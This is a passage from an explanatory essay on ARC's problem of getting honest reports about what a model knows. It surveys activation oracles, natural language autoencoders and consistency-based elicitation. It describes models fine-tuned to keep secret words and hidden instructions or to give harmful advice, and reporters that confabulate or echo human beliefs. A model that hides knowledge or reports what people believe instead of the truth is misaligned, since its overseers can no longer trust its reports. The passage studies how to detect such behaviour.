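The nearest thing to ARC's reporter is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million questions, all of which the researchers knew the answers to. Some were about the instructions that the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

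The oracles were then tested on the secret-keeping models, although they had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. Asked a single question, an oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the hidden instructions it scored 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four tasks, which also included identifying the harmful advice a model had learned to give.

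This is evidence that a reporter trained on questions people can answer may also report facts that the text doesn't contain. The secrets existed only in the fine-tuned models, so an oracle couldn't find them by imitating someone who had read the prompt. But 21% is far from reliable, and an oracle starts out as a copy of the model it reads, which probably makes that model's concepts easy to translate. ARC's breaker, however, can choose a predictor whose concepts no language model shares.

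An oracle could answer many other questions correctly without translating. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how it might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader would. This is close to human simulation, with text in place of footage. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this by giving the describing model only the text, and on some tasks the activations appeared to add nothing.

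Natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations well enough for a second model to reconstruct them, and they show how the reward itself affects honesty. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracked several abilities over 500 rounds of training, all of which improved during the first 100. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

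Rewarding claims that a judge could verify and penalizing claims it could disprove made the checkable claims much more accurate, but the judge can't correct claims that nobody can check. The descriptions became vague when the researchers did this throughout training, so they used it only for a short final stage.

The same experiments also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could reveal why it had answered wrongly. The prompt gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used a description of its activations to decide whether the mark had misled it. Performance on this task stopped improving early, and none of the changes to the method helped. This may be because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the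 mark. If so, even an honest reporter could not extract that information from them.

Such descriptions revealed knowledge in Qwen3-8B, such as an author's native language, that may also have been latent only because the model is weak. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did even with the descriptions. At least for these facts, which were in human terms, the difficulty was putting them into words.

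### Penalties without a direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained reporters with ARC's penalties on complexity or computation time and checked whether training then favors honest ones. Linear probes are very simple reporters, but their designers fix their complexity in advance, so training does not select between a short simulator and a long translator.

Consistency has come closer to being tested. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) had a model label a dataset by searching for answers that best predicted one another and didn't contradict each other. Training on these labels can work about as well as training on correct ones. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested that rule.

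*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates such methods to simplicity. The most coherent set of answers is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe for someone who already has the pretrained model. Searching for coherence is therefore a kind of complexity penalty on the answers rather than on the reporter that computes them. It should favour whichever answers are simpler to describe given the model, whether those are the true ones or the ones people believe.

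Researchers could test ARC's penalties on the quirky models. They would need a Bob whose mistakes take substantial reasoning to predict, a truth that takes many bits to read out, and reporters large enough to do either. They could then vary the two penalties separately and see at which settings training switches from producing a reporter that tells the truth to one that gives Bob's answers.
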